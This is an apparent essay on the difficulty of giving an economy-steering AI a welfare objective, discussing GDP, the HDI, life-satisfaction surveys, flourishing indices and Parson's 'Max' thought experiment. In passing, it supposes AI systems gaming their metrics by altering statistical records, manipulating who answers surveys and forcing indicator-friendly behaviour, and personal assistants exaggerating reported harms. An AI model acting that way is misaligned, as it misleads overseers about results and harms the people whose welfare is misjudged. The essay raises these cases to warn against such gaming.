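Scitovsky's solution was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This stops the planner from going back and forth between A and B, but it doesn't determine which is better. If the winners actually compensated the losers, the problem would not arise in this form. After Bob has given Ann a trout, she has what she most wants, so going back to two loaves would make her worse off.

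These reversals are unlikely to matter much in an hourly electricity auction, because one hour's result hardly changes what anybody can afford to bid in the next. They are a more serious problem for an AI that sets taxes and prices for a whole economy. Its decisions make some people richer and others poorer, which changes the willingness to pay that the AI uses to judge those decisions.

### Whose welfare does a market maximise?

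In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed how a market's result corresponds to a particular set of weights on people's welfare. Under the usual conditions, including competition and diminishing returns from consumption, a market equilibrium maximises

a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …,

where W₁ is the first person's welfare, a₁ is the weight on it, and so on for everybody else. Each person's weight is 1/λ, where λ is the amount that an extra dollar adds to that person's welfare.

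Someone buying electricity in a competitive market keeps buying until one more unit would add λ × price to her welfare, which is what she could get by spending the money on something else. A planner maximising the weighted sum of people's welfare would share out electricity until one more unit added the same amount to that sum, whoever received it. If each person's weight is 1/λ, that amount is (1/λ) × λ × price, which is the price. Everyone faces the same price, so the market has already shared out electricity as this planner would.

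For the two households, λ is 1 divided by income, so the weights are 200,000 and 20,000. Multiplying the first household's gain of 0.002 by 200,000 gives 400, and multiplying the second's gain of 0.01 by 20,000 gives 200, which are the original bids. An AI that adds up bids therefore in effect counts the richer household's welfare ten times as heavily as the poorer one's, even if nobody specified that weighting.

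Some economists have used such weights deliberately. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's 1996 climate model, RICE, divides the world into regions. If a model like this weighted everyone's welfare equally, its optimal policy would include enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones. Negishi weights prevent this by counting welfare in rich regions more heavily. These weights may help predict what governments will agree to, but they are a strange basis for deciding what governments should do.

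The weights in Negishi's result depend on what people own, so redistributing income before trading begins would make the weights more equal. The result therefore doesn't show that markets are unfair. The operator of an electricity auction can reasonably leave redistribution to the government, but the builders of an AI that steers the whole economy would be choosing the weights themselves.

### What an hour without power is worth

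Adding up bids doesn't work when people have no chance to bid. When a grid runs short of electricity, its operator cuts off whole districts, and a household there can't offer more to stay connected. Regulators instead use the *value of lost load*, an estimate of what a unit of electricity is worth to customers who would otherwise lose it. The European Commission's regulation requires exchanges to take such an estimate into account when they propose maximum prices.

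Researchers can estimate the cost of a power cut by asking customers what they would pay to avoid one, or by dividing a region's economic output by the electricity it uses. Surveys give more weight to richer people, and output figures leave out benefits such as a warm bedroom. The cost also depends on who loses power, for how long and in what weather. But the software needs one number to cover both an empty office and a house where someone uses an oxygen machine.

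*Texas watchdog says grid operator made $16-billion error* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes how a deep freeze knocked out nearly half of Texas's power generation in February 2021. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered blackouts. On February 15, the state regulator noted in an emergency order that prices had at times been as low as about $1,200 per MWh while customers had no power. The pricing software underestimated the shortage because it left out demand from customers who had been cut off. The regulator told ERCOT to hold the price at $9,000 per MWh, or $9 for running a small electric heater for an hour.

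There was a good case for this. A very high price gives every station that can run a strong reason to do so, and it pays factories to shut down and leave power for homes. Texas also relied mainly on electricity sales to pay for its power stations, so stations that stand idle for most of the year had to recover their costs in a few expensive hours. If regulators lowered the price in every emergency, companies would build fewer of these stations. (During the freeze itself, the effect was probably limited, because a station with frozen equipment couldn't start at any price.)

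The case became much weaker once the blackouts were over. ERCOT withdrew its last blackout instruction at 11:55 p.m. on February 17 but kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on February 19. Potomac Economics (2021), the state's independent market monitor, estimated that this overpriced electricity by $16 billion. Buyers' real losses were smaller, because many suppliers owned power stations or had already agreed a price. Potomac Economics calculated that its recommended corrections would change companies' bills and receipts by $5.1 billion:

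- $3.2 billion for electricity in the real-time market.
- $1 billion for payments linked to reserves. Stations were offering power for much less than $9,000, and ERCOT had to compensate them for profits they would have made by selling more at that price. In effect, it paid for electricity that nobody needed or produced.
- $900 million for reserves that ERCOT had priced above $9,000. Potomac Economics pointed out that it makes no sense to value backup power more highly than the electricity it protects.

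The governor, the lieutenant governor and 28 of the state's 31 senators called for a reversal, according to S&P Global. The regulator ordered companies to return payments for reserves they had failed to provide, but it let the electricity prices stand, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout (and Texas Two-Step)* (2021). Potomac Economics acknowledged that changing the prices would have drawbacks, because traders had already settled many other contracts at the original prices and generators could have understood the high price as an instruction to keep running. It still recommended correcting at least the two smaller errors, because buyers had little or no way to protect themselves against them.

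This dispute would have been almost irrelevant to an AI that maximised total surplus, because sellers received what buyers overpaid, so the overcharge itself didn't change the total. It lowered total surplus only through side effects, such as when a factory stayed shut for 33 hours even though its owners would have paid what the electricity cost to produce.

Texas reduced its maximum electricity price to $5,000 per megawatt-hour because the regulator had changed its mind about how to balance the cost to buyers against the incentive to build power stations. Electricity was still just as valuable to a family in an unheated house.

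### Mises and Neurath on a common unit

The software in Texas could account for a power cut only after someone had put a price on it. A century earlier, two Austrians had argued about whether money could be the common unit for all economic choices. The philosopher and economist Otto Neurath proposed a system of central planning in 1919 and partly put it into practice in Bavaria, according to *Max*. The economist Ludwig von Mises became his best-known critic.

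Neurath thought planners should calculate "in kind", without money. They would draw up several complete plans for the economy, each setting out how much housing, food, coal and working time it involved, and people would choose between whole plans. His example was the choice between burning more coal and making miners and other workers do more by hand. The right answer depends partly on whether new sources of energy will appear, and partly on how much people today care if a later generation freezes. Neurath denied that planners could convert these considerations into any common unit and add them up.

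Mises accepted that people could choose directly between things they consume, but he thought the difficulty lay in production. Suppose a planner can get the same electricity from a dam, a gas-fired power station or a wind farm. Each needs a different mixture of steel, concrete, land and skilled labour, all of which have thousands of other uses. A list of the quantities doesn't show which option would leave people with the most of everything else. Prices give an indication, because other builders are bidding for the same steel. Mises argued that if the state owned all the steel and machinery, nobody would trade them, so they would have no meaningful prices.

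He also had a good reply to the objection that some things have no price. If a dam would spoil a beautiful waterfall, market prices don't include the loss. But prices might show that the dam would save $10 million compared with the next-best option, and people can then ask whether the waterfall is worth $10 million to them. That is much easier than comparing two lists of materials with thousands of entries.

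The best reply on Neurath's side is that the $10 million is not a neutral starting point. Prices reflect how much money people have, as the two households show, and people who aren't yet born can't bid for coal. Doing most of the calculation in money therefore settles part of the question before anyone asks about the waterfall. People still have to decide whether to build the dam, and they may disagree.

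Faster computers don't resolve this. *Max* recounts how the economist Oskar Lange answered Mises by proposing that planners find workable prices by trial and error, and how Friedrich Hayek doubted that they could gather enough information. Lange later replied that computers had made the problem easy. Euphemia now solves this kind of problem in minutes, but most of its information comes from companies that own power stations and lose money if they misjudge their offers, which supports Mises. Its designers' rule for sharing shortages and the $9,000 in Texas support Neurath, because people had to choose both and couldn't derive either from bids.

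In the version of a planner AI that *Max* finds most promising, markets would set prices for steel and concrete, and the AI would add taxes and subsidies to account for pollution and other effects on outsiders. But to set each tax, the AI would need a figure for the harm. If burning coal today leaves people colder in a hundred years, someone alive now has to choose the figure for that harm on their behalf.

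## Can GDP or an index of wellbeing stand for prosperity?

An AI that steers an economy couldn't look up total surplus, because nobody can observe what everyone in a country would be willing to pay for everything. Governments publish GDP, usually every quarter, and ministers already treat its growth as a sign of success. But GDP measures production, and a country can produce more while its people live no better. Broader indices add health, schooling or people's own reports of how they are doing, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

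### What GDP counts and what it leaves out

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Including only final products prevents double counting. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for $1 and the bakery turns it into a $3 loaf, GDP rises by $3, not $4. State schools and other public services have no market price, so statisticians mostly value them at what they cost to provide.

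GDP measures what people pay, which can differ greatly from what they gain. In the town's trout market, competing fishmongers sell 8 kilograms a day at $2, which adds $16 to GDP. A single fishmonger who sells 4 kilograms at $6 adds $24. If her AI charges every buyer the most that buyer would pay, she adds $48 and consumer surplus is zero. Statisticians correct part of this problem by calculating *real* GDP, which values every year's output at the same prices. At $2 a kilogram, the fishmonger who halves the supply cuts trout's contribution from $16 to $8. An AI would at least need real GDP as its objective.

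Real GDP leaves out most of what people do for each other without pay. If two neighbours each look after their own children, their work adds nothing to GDP. If each pays the other $100 a day to look after the other's children, GDP rises by $200 a day, although the children get the same amount of care. Leisure doesn't count either, so an AI that maximised GDP would give no weight to a worker's lost evening. GDP also doesn't depend on who receives the income. It can even fall when people gain. If a free AI tutor replaces a human tutor who charges $40 a lesson, GDP falls by $40 a lesson unless the human tutor finds other paid work.

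Depletion matters more for an AI that plans years ahead. If a fleet empties a lake of trout in five years, GDP includes each year's catch and never subtracts the lost stock. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, gives the example of Eastern Africa, where GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 while an index of biodiversity intactness fell from 73% to 68%.

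Some spending raises GDP but only restores what people had before. If a grocer's night deliveries wake the neighbors and they soundproof their houses, both the deliveries and the soundproofing add to GDP. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) gives other examples, such as repairs after cyberattacks or environmental damage. If the repair workers would otherwise have been idle, GDP would be higher with the damage than without it.

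Economists have known about these gaps from the start. Simon Kuznets, who designed much of the system behind the figures, warned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called for statistics to put less emphasis on production and more on people's wellbeing and on whether it can last.

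None of them wanted to abolish GDP. Growth has paid for hospitals, schools and roads, and the expert group gives growth some indirect credit for longer lives and lower infant mortality. In a poor country, an AI that raised GDP would probably improve most people's lives for a long time. The planner that sacrificed clean air for output also did well at first. In Northern America, where incomes are already high, GDP per person grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic.

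### Thirty-one indicators and no total

In May 2026 the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to publish alongside GDP. They include household income, healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care, homicides, loneliness, air pollution, the richest 1%'s share of wealth, and stocks of natural assets. Many countries already collect data for close to half of the indicators, because those come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

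The dashboard covers much more than GDP, but an AI can't maximise 31 numbers at once, for the reason Jensen gave about managers with several goals. If a policy raises incomes and makes people lonelier, the dashboard doesn't settle whether to adopt it. The group's members discussed combining the indicators into a headline number but couldn't agree on one. They described two possibilities. The first starts with household income per person and reduces it in countries that are more unequal than a fixed global benchmark. The second makes the same adjustment, then reduces the figure further for poor results in areas such as health and air quality.

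Governments also disagree about how many headline numbers to use, if any. After more than 160 submissions, a paper went to member states in September. It found that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index (United Nations, 2026). Spain and Malaysia are leading the next round of talks, which resumed in November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

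People can use the dashboard without resolving this, because they can look at all the numbers and argue about each decision as it comes up. The builders of an AI with a single objective would have to resolve it beforehand.

### What happens when output becomes the target

Soviet planners told factories how much to produce and judged managers by whether they met the plan. *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958) treats the choice of these measures as a problem in its own right.

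The best-known illustration is a joke about a nail factory. With a target in tonnes, the factory makes one gigantic nail, and when planners switch to counting nails, it makes millions of tiny ones. The giant nail comes from a satirical cartoon, though people often retell the story as fact.

The documented problems are harder to spot. A declassified CIA analysis concluded that official Soviet growth figures were too high, partly because of double counting. Soviet statisticians added up the total output of every enterprise, including the value of materials bought from other enterprises. A combined mill and bakery would report $3 for a loaf of bread, but a separate mill and bakery would report $1 for the flour and $3 for the loaf, or $4 in total. Splitting the combined enterprise in two would therefore raise recorded output by a third with no increase in the amount of bread produced.

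The second was inflation disguised as new products. Suppose a factory stops making a lathe that costs 100 roubles and sells a barely different one for 130. If statisticians treat the new lathe as a better one, they will record 30% growth, although the factory makes the same number of lathes. The analysts could tell something was wrong because the physical quantities of individual products were too low for the overall plans to have succeeded. Grain figures had a similar flaw because officials quietly switched from measuring the crop in the barn to estimating the crop standing in the field, which includes grain that never reaches the barn.

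GDP avoids the double counting because it includes only final goods. It is still open to disguised inflation, since statisticians have to judge how much of a price rise reflects better quality. An AI that maximised GDP could relabel products just as the factories did.

Governments also seem to exaggerate GDP itself. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. More economic activity usually means more light, and governments can't easily fake the satellite data. If all governments reported honestly, the same increase in light should go with roughly the same increase in reported GDP everywhere, after allowing for other differences between countries. Martinez found that it went with more reported growth in autocracies, and estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%.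 At that rate, a country that grew by 2% a year would report 2.7%. After 20 years, it would report total growth of 70% instead of 49%.

The lights can't prove that anyone falsified a particular number, and autocracies may differ from democracies in some way that Martinez didn't account for. But the details fit manipulation better than a harmless difference. The gap is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer checks. In an earlier version of the research, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap widened in years of low growth and before elections. Martinez also told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't verify, and avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries can check.

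Statisticians may have good reason to report what their rulers want. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cites an extreme case, in which the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results. The problem is milder in democracies, where Chan and co-authors found that overstating growth by about 1% tended to precede a 0.5% rise in voters' support for the government.

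An AI that ran an economy might also run many of the systems that produce its statistics, such as tax records and payments. It could then raise its score by changing the records. People could guard against this by leaving measurement to someone the AI can't influence and checking the results against independent evidence, as Martinez did with night-time light. But night-time light is a good check partly because nobody has had much reason to manipulate it. If it became the target, an AI could raise its score by leaving street lamps on all night.

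### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

The UN's Human Development Index (HDI) is meant to improve on GDP by combining income, education and life expectancy into a single number between 0 and 1. It gives the three equal weight, which the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary".

Equal weights can produce very unequal results. Since 2010 the HDI has been the cube root of three scores multiplied together. The life expectancy score rises with each year above a minimum of 20. The income score rises with the logarithm of average income above a minimum, which was $163 a year in the 2010 index. Any formula like this sets an exchange rate between income and years of life, even if its designers never chose one. For a country with average income y and life expectancy L, the value of one more year is approximately

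y × ln(y/163)/(L − 20).

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, used 2008 data to calculate the dollar values that the Human Development Index implies for an extra year of life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) gives $0.51 for Zimbabwe and $5.51 for Liberia. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) gives $8,800 for Qatar.

Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its average income, about $176, was only just above the minimum. This put its income score close to zero, so an extra 51 cents raised the score by nearly 4%, about as much as an extra year of life raised the life expectancy score. An AI told to maximise Zimbabwe's HDI would have accepted a policy that cut average life expectancy by a year but raised income by 52 cents per person.

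The old HDI added its three scores together, so a gain in one could fully make up for a loss in another. The UN switched to multiplying them so that a very low score would be harder to offset, but the change also reduced the value the index placed on longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new index valued schooling at many times its economic return. With these weights, an AI that maximised the index might well have closed clinics to pay for schools.

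Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, argued that these exchange rates were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was incorrect. His position is reasonable if people use the HDI only to compare countries and start a discussion. Ravallion replied that anyone who objected to the old formula because it let components substitute for each other was already objecting to its exchange rates. If an AI used the HDI as its objective, the exchange rates would clearly be relevant, because they would affect every decision it made.

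It is hard to find a better formula than the HDI's. Ravallion preferred an alternative index. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that the alternative made more sensible tradeoffs between its components, but that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. So a good record of ranking countries wouldn't show that an index is safe to maximise.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

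Another approach lets people do the weighing themselves. Surveys often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Researchers can use the average rating directly, or estimate how much health, income and other things affect the ratings and use those estimates as weights in an index. The ratings also reflect things that incomes and hospital records don't, such as whether people feel respected at work.

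But people get used to their circumstances. In a small study from 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than other people. People paralysed in accidents were less happy, but by less than one might expect. Sen made the related point that long-lasting poverty and oppression can teach people to want little and to say they are content with it.

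An AI that maximised reported satisfaction would therefore get little credit for lasting improvements and little penalty for slow decline. If the air became 1% dirtier each year, people might get used to it and give the same answers, even while dying younger. The AI could also leave contented poor people as they were, since education might raise their expectations faster than their incomes.

The AI could also raise the survey answers more directly. It might show people how much worse their neighbours are doing, or send out the survey just after tax refunds arrive. It could also change who replies. If two people in ten rate their lives at 3 and the other eight rate theirs at 7, the average is 6.2. If the two unhappy people stop replying, the average rises to 7 even though nobody's life has changed.

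Some cases are less obviously cheating. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that using a chatbot for company may make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. But they may also spend less time with their families and have fewer people to call when they are ill, and a loneliness survey could miss this. The paper cites a three-week experiment in which people with a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with meeting others in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. The experiment mainly compared this chatbot with a neutral one, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of using any chatbot at all.

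### Making flourishing the measure of success

Ruan and colleagues propose measuring *flourishing*, which they define as how far all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and would measure each by combining surveys with other records. For financial wellbeing, they would include people's worries about paying bills as well as their savings and debts. Spiritual wellbeing covers meaning, purpose and hope, with or without religion.

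A weighted average of the six scores gives a total, F. *Return on Flourishing* is the change in F divided by the resources invested. Ruan and colleagues also suggest an objective for AI systems:

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit or another conventional measure, and α and β are weights. They expect flourishing to become the dominant term, with β approaching 1, as AI makes goods abundant.

This objective has a similar problem to the HDI. Suppose Π is in dollars, F runs from 0 to 10, and both weights are 1. Then $11 of extra profit outweighs a fall in flourishing from 10 to 0. Flourishing dominates only if α is very small or someone has converted profit and flourishing to a common scale. That conversion sets an exchange rate between money and everything else. The weights inside F set more exchange rates, such as the one between clean rivers and secure jobs. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that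 they have no empirical basis for the weights yet.

Return on Flourishing would also be a poor objective because it is a ratio. A $1,000 project that adds 2 points has twice the return of a $1 million project that adds 1,000 points. An AI that maximised the ratio would choose the smaller project, even if it had the money for the larger one.

Ruan and colleagues require more than a higher total. An AI system passes their test only if it increases overall flourishing compared with a realistic alternative, keeps every dimension above an agreed minimum, and causes no affected group an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under different weights and assumptions, and the system must do at least as well as other feasible designs. In their hypothetical example, a company brings in AI that changes about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy,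 financial security and meaningful work. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains with staff.

Ruan's companion paper sets out the underlying theory, which defines value as the lasting difference something makes to people's ability to flourish within social and planetary limits. Ruan deliberately avoids giving a formula. Governments would keep using GDP where it works well, such as in estimating how much tax they can raise, and would publish separate accounts of flourishing, its distribution, AI's contribution to it, and risks to the future.

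Nobody has tested either proposal in the field, though both papers recommend pilots in companies. Ruan and colleagues cite a related benchmark that scored 28 AI models on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning and faith. It graded only the models' answers, so it couldn't show whether anyone's life had improved. It also multiplied the scores together, as the HDI does, so one score near zero could dominate the result.

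Ruan says these measures would also be gamed "if treated as targets without safeguards". The safeguards include using several kinds of evidence, letting independent bodies control the indicators and change them from time to time, auditing for manipulation, and publishing the separate scores as well as any total. Ruan expects them to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

Some of the wellbeing indicators that Ruan and colleagues suggest, such as divorce rates and the share of people who practise mindfulness, would be easy to manipulate. An AI could lower the first by making divorce expensive and raise the second by scheduling compulsory sessions at work. Sickness absence could fall because staff are healthier or because they are afraid to stay at home, and Ruan and colleagues warn that such records are ambiguous. Changing the indicators regularly would make manipulation less worthwhile, but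 it would also make one year harder to compare with the next.

The two papers are somewhat inconsistent about how an AI should use the measures. *Optimising for Flourishing* recommends building flourishing directly into AI objectives, but warns against treating Return on Flourishing as a ready-made reward or maximising it without human oversight. Ruan says developers should not use the theory as a model's only reward. The warnings are more convincing than the recommendation. People could use the six scores to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw an AI with a narrower objective, and the scores would be more trustworthy because the AI would gain nothing by raising them.

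## What must be decided before social welfare can be calculated?

People can weigh the indicators on a dashboard for themselves, but the builders of an AI that steers an economy would need a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines every person's wellbeing into one number for society. To write one, they have to decide what makes a person better off and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

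Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, worked through these decisions in *Max*, his thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy. He assumed that the AI, also called Max, has unlimited computing power, so better hardware would not remove any difficulties that remain.

### Three ways to run an economy

Parson assumed that goods would still be scarce, that some people would still work, mostly in firms, and that everyone would choose for themselves what to buy. He then compared three versions of Max.

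Quantity Max tells every firm what it will receive and what it must produce. Even if its calculations are perfect and the bakery gets the right amount of flour, the baker still decides how much care to take over the bread and how to treat her staff. She gains nothing by baking well, and Max can't monitor everything she does, so she may keep some of the butter for herself. Max could give her more detailed orders, but then there would be little point in having a manager.

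Price Max sets every price but lets firms decide what to make and keep much of the profit, so the baker now has a reason to waste less and to please her customers. But to find the right prices, it needs data on every resource, production method and taste in the country. If it succeeds, most of its prices will be close to those a competitive market would have produced without it.

Pigovian Max therefore starts from market prices. The name comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful side effects. A buyer and a seller agree a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy before the sale goes through. A night delivery that wakes the neighbours would cost the grocer extra, and a vaccination would cost the patient less. Max would also take away the extra profit from market power, so firms would have little reason to seek that power.

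Parson preferred this version because markets supply most of the information and people stay free to trade, while Max corrects what prices leave out. Its weakness is that it relies on traders to report the first price honestly. If a baker and a grocer know that Max will tax a sale in proportion to its price, they can agree on a low price and pay the rest privately. Parson accepted that Max might sometimes have to check market prices by calculating them itself.

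### Can Max do without a welfare function?

Parson thought Max might not need an explicit welfare function if it only corrects missing information, market power and externalities. To tax a factory's smoke, Max would estimate what the smoke costs each household nearby and add up the results. That requires a common unit, such as dollars, but nobody has to write down whose wellbeing matters more.

Measuring harm in dollars still involves a value judgment. Suppose a factory could open in either of two districts with 100 households each. Each household in the richer district would pay $50 a month to avoid the smoke, while each in the poorer district would pay $10, because that is all they can spare. Max would charge the factory $5,000 a month in the richer district and $1,000 in the poorer one, so the factory would open in the poorer district. As with total surplus, a narrowly tasked Max would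 be using a welfare function that nobody wrote down.

Suppose a more ambitious Max knows that a shopper would pay up to $9 for a trout that costs $2 to supply. Any price in between benefits both the shopper and the seller, so Max has to decide how to divide the $7 between them. It could follow a fixed rule, such as half each, without knowing anything else about them. But it could also charge a poor shopper $3 and a rich one $8, which over millions of sales would make the country more equal. For that it needs a written formula that specifies how much more a poor shopper's dollar counts than a rich one's.

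Parson worried about where such fine adjustments might lead. Max could treat misery at work as an externality and charge firms that employ abusive managers, which many people would welcome. But people also upset others outside work, and a government could use the same method to tax them for being grumpy, for their private vices or for holding unpopular religious beliefs.

### What makes one person better off?

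Economists usually rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer and often what is good for them. Parson defended this assumption as a foundation for free societies, since relying on it is generally safer than letting officials decide what people need. He also called the assumption obviously false in many cases. People take addictive drugs, put off saving for retirement, and neglect friendships they later miss. Some companies make their money from these lapses. If Max treated every purchase as evidence of benefit to the buyer, it would score a gambler's hundredth losing bet as highly as groceries at the same price.

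Parson proposed giving everyone a personal AI assistant, which he called Mini-Max. It would watch what its owner does, ask about her hopes and regrets, and build a model of her considered preferences, meaning what she wants when she isn't swayed by habit, impulse or other people's manipulation. It would tell Max only what Max needs to set taxes and subsidies, and keep the rest private. He based this on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for preventing AI assistants from making serious errors on their users' behalf.

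Max would act on these models only by changing prices. If a man has told his assistant that he wants to stop after two beers, Max might raise the price of his third from $5 to $12 and pay the extra $7 into his pension. He can still buy the beer, and neither the brewery nor the treasury gets the extra money.

The surcharge is gentler than a ban, but someone still has to decide which of Max's wishes is the considered one. At breakfast he wanted two beers, and at ten in the evening he wants three. The breakfast wish may be wiser, or it may be what he thought he ought to tell the assistant. If he can change the model while he is at the bar, the outcome again depends on whatever he chooses at the time. If changes take effect only the next morning, the designers have favored his breakfast wish. The surcharge also works mainly on people who are short of money, since a rich man will hardly notice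 $7.

The assistants might not report honestly, either. Suppose Max asks 100 households' assistants how much the night lorries cost their owners, and taxes deliveries accordingly. An assistant that reports $50 when the true figure is $5 gets its owner quieter nights at no expense to her. An assistant that works only for its owner will therefore exaggerate unless Max can check its claims or penalise exaggeration. Parson recognised that an owner's interests could conflict with Max's aims, but left it for other work.

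### Robbins's objection

Even if every assistant gives Max an honest and accurate model, Max can't add the models together without a common scale. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that observation can't supply one. We can see that Ann and Bob both choose trout over bread, but no experiment shows whether Ann enjoys trout more than Bob does. If a planner multiplies Bob's welfare score by three, the new score predicts the same choices by Bob, but it will change what the planner does for him.

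In 1938 Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think he could refute the claim scientifically. He treated people as equally capable of happiness because he thought it right, and he wanted economists to admit that this was an ethical choice.

Despite Robbins's objection, parents weigh one person's interests against another's whenever they divide a cake, and governments do the same whenever they set an income tax. Builders of a planner AI can't avoid this choice by giving everyone the same weight, because uniform weights are also a value judgment, as Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. They describe a school that uses a model to predict which pupils will pass an exam if they get extra help. If the school maximises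 the number of passes, it counts a pass the same for a pupil who badly needs the qualification and for one who would have been fine without it.

Parson thought that a liberal state would have to use some form of sum of individual wellbeing, with equal weights by default and perhaps larger ones for the worst off. That conclusion is rather hasty, because John Rawls, probably the best-known liberal theorist of the last century, rejected such sums. He argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that basic liberties come first, and that inequalities in income are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off group.

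### How much more does a poor person's gain count?

Parson suggested that once each person's wellbeing is on a common scale, four parameters might come close to specifying the whole social welfare function: aversion to inequality, a discount rate, aversion to risk, and the weight given to non-material things such as the environment.

Economists often express *inequality aversion* with the formula

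W = Σ c^(1−ε)/(1−ε),

where c is each person's income, Σ means adding up over everybody, and ε (epsilon) is inequality aversion. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of c instead. An extra dollar adds c^(−ε) to the total. If ε is zero, it adds the same amount whoever gets it, and W is just total income. As ε rises, a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone poorer.

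Suppose an AI can give two people incomes of 100 and 20, or of 60 and 40. Moving from the first pair to the second takes 40 from one person, gives 20 to the other and loses the remaining 20.

| ε | Value of a dollar to someone on 20, compared with someone on 100 | Better pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 100 and 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 100 and 20 |
| 1 | 5 times | 60 and 40 |
| 1.4 | 9.5 times | 60 and 40 |
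| 2 | 25 times | 60 and 40 |

The ranking changes near ε = 0.7, so two people who agree on every fact about these incomes could still give the AI opposite instructions if one chose ε = 0.5 and the other chose ε = 1.

The table assumes that both people get the same benefit from the same income, the assumption Robbins questioned. At ε = 1, the AI would switch back to 100 and 20 if the first person's wellbeing counted at least 1.36 times as much as the second's. Some choices are much less sensitive to this weighting. If the alternative to 60 and 40 were 100 and 1, the first person's wellbeing would have to count more than seven times as much. So an AI with only a rough common scale could settle the extreme cases but would have to guess in close ones.

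### Time, risk and things money doesn't buy

The discount rate has even larger effects. A loss of $1,000,000 in 100 years counts as about $249,000 today at a rate of 1.4%, and as about $4,700 at 5.5%. An AI using the lower rate would spend up to 53 times as much to prevent it. Roughly these rates were behind a disagreement over climate change between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, wanted large cuts in emissions soon, while Nordhaus favoured a slower start.

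The rate is not independent of inequality aversion. If incomes grow by g a year, a dollar next year goes to somebody slightly richer, so the formula above gives it about ε × g less value. Many economists also subtract a little, δ, for the passage of time itself. The discount rate is then approximately

r = δ + ε × g.

Stern used about 0.1% for δ, 1 for ε and 1.3% for growth, which gives 1.4%. Nordhaus used about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. Most of the difference comes from ε and growth, although people often present the dispute as one about whether future generations matter less, which is what δ measures. With Stern's δ and Nordhaus's other two figures, the rate would still be 4.1%, and the loss would count as only about $18,000.

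A planner that cares more about inequality will spend less on the future if it expects future people to be richer. A legislature that raised ε to help today's poor could therefore unintentionally cut spending on flood defences for the next century. If the planner expects climate change to leave future people poorer than people today, g is negative and the same concern for inequality makes it spend more.

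*Risk aversion* overlaps with inequality aversion too. Suppose one policy will give everyone an income of 50, and another will give everyone the same income, either 100 or 20 at even odds. The gamble has an average of 60, and the formula ranks it above the certain 50 at ε = 0.5 and below it at ε = 1, much as it did with the two people. The economist John Harsanyi used this similarity in the 1950s, when he suggested judging a society as if one had an equal chance of being anybody in it. But some people care that the gamble leaves everyone equal whatever happens, whereas giving one person 100 and another 20 leaves one of them poor for certain. Parson listed the two parameters separately, which allows for this difference, but then a single ε can't represent both.

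The fourth parameter might do the most to determine the size of the economy. Suppose the planner with 100 units to divide between output, x, and clean air, y, now maximises

W = (1 − w) ln x + w ln y,

where w is the weight on clean air. The best plan puts 100 × w units into clean air. At w = 0.5 the planner splits its resources evenly, and at w = 0.1 it puts 90 units into output. Parson expected this weight to be the main control on how much the economy produces, because production uses materials and energy that damage the environment.

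It is also the vaguest of the four, because a real planner would have to include quiet streets, rivers, wildlife and time with family as well as clean air. To give all of these a single weight, someone must first combine them into one number, which raises the problems of the Human Development Index again.

### How the United States chose its numbers

Governments already choose some of these parameters. The US Office of Management and Budget issues guidance, called Circular A-4, on how federal agencies should compare the costs and benefits of new regulations. The 2003 version set discount rates of 7% and 3%. A November 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects after 2163, according to the National Law Review.

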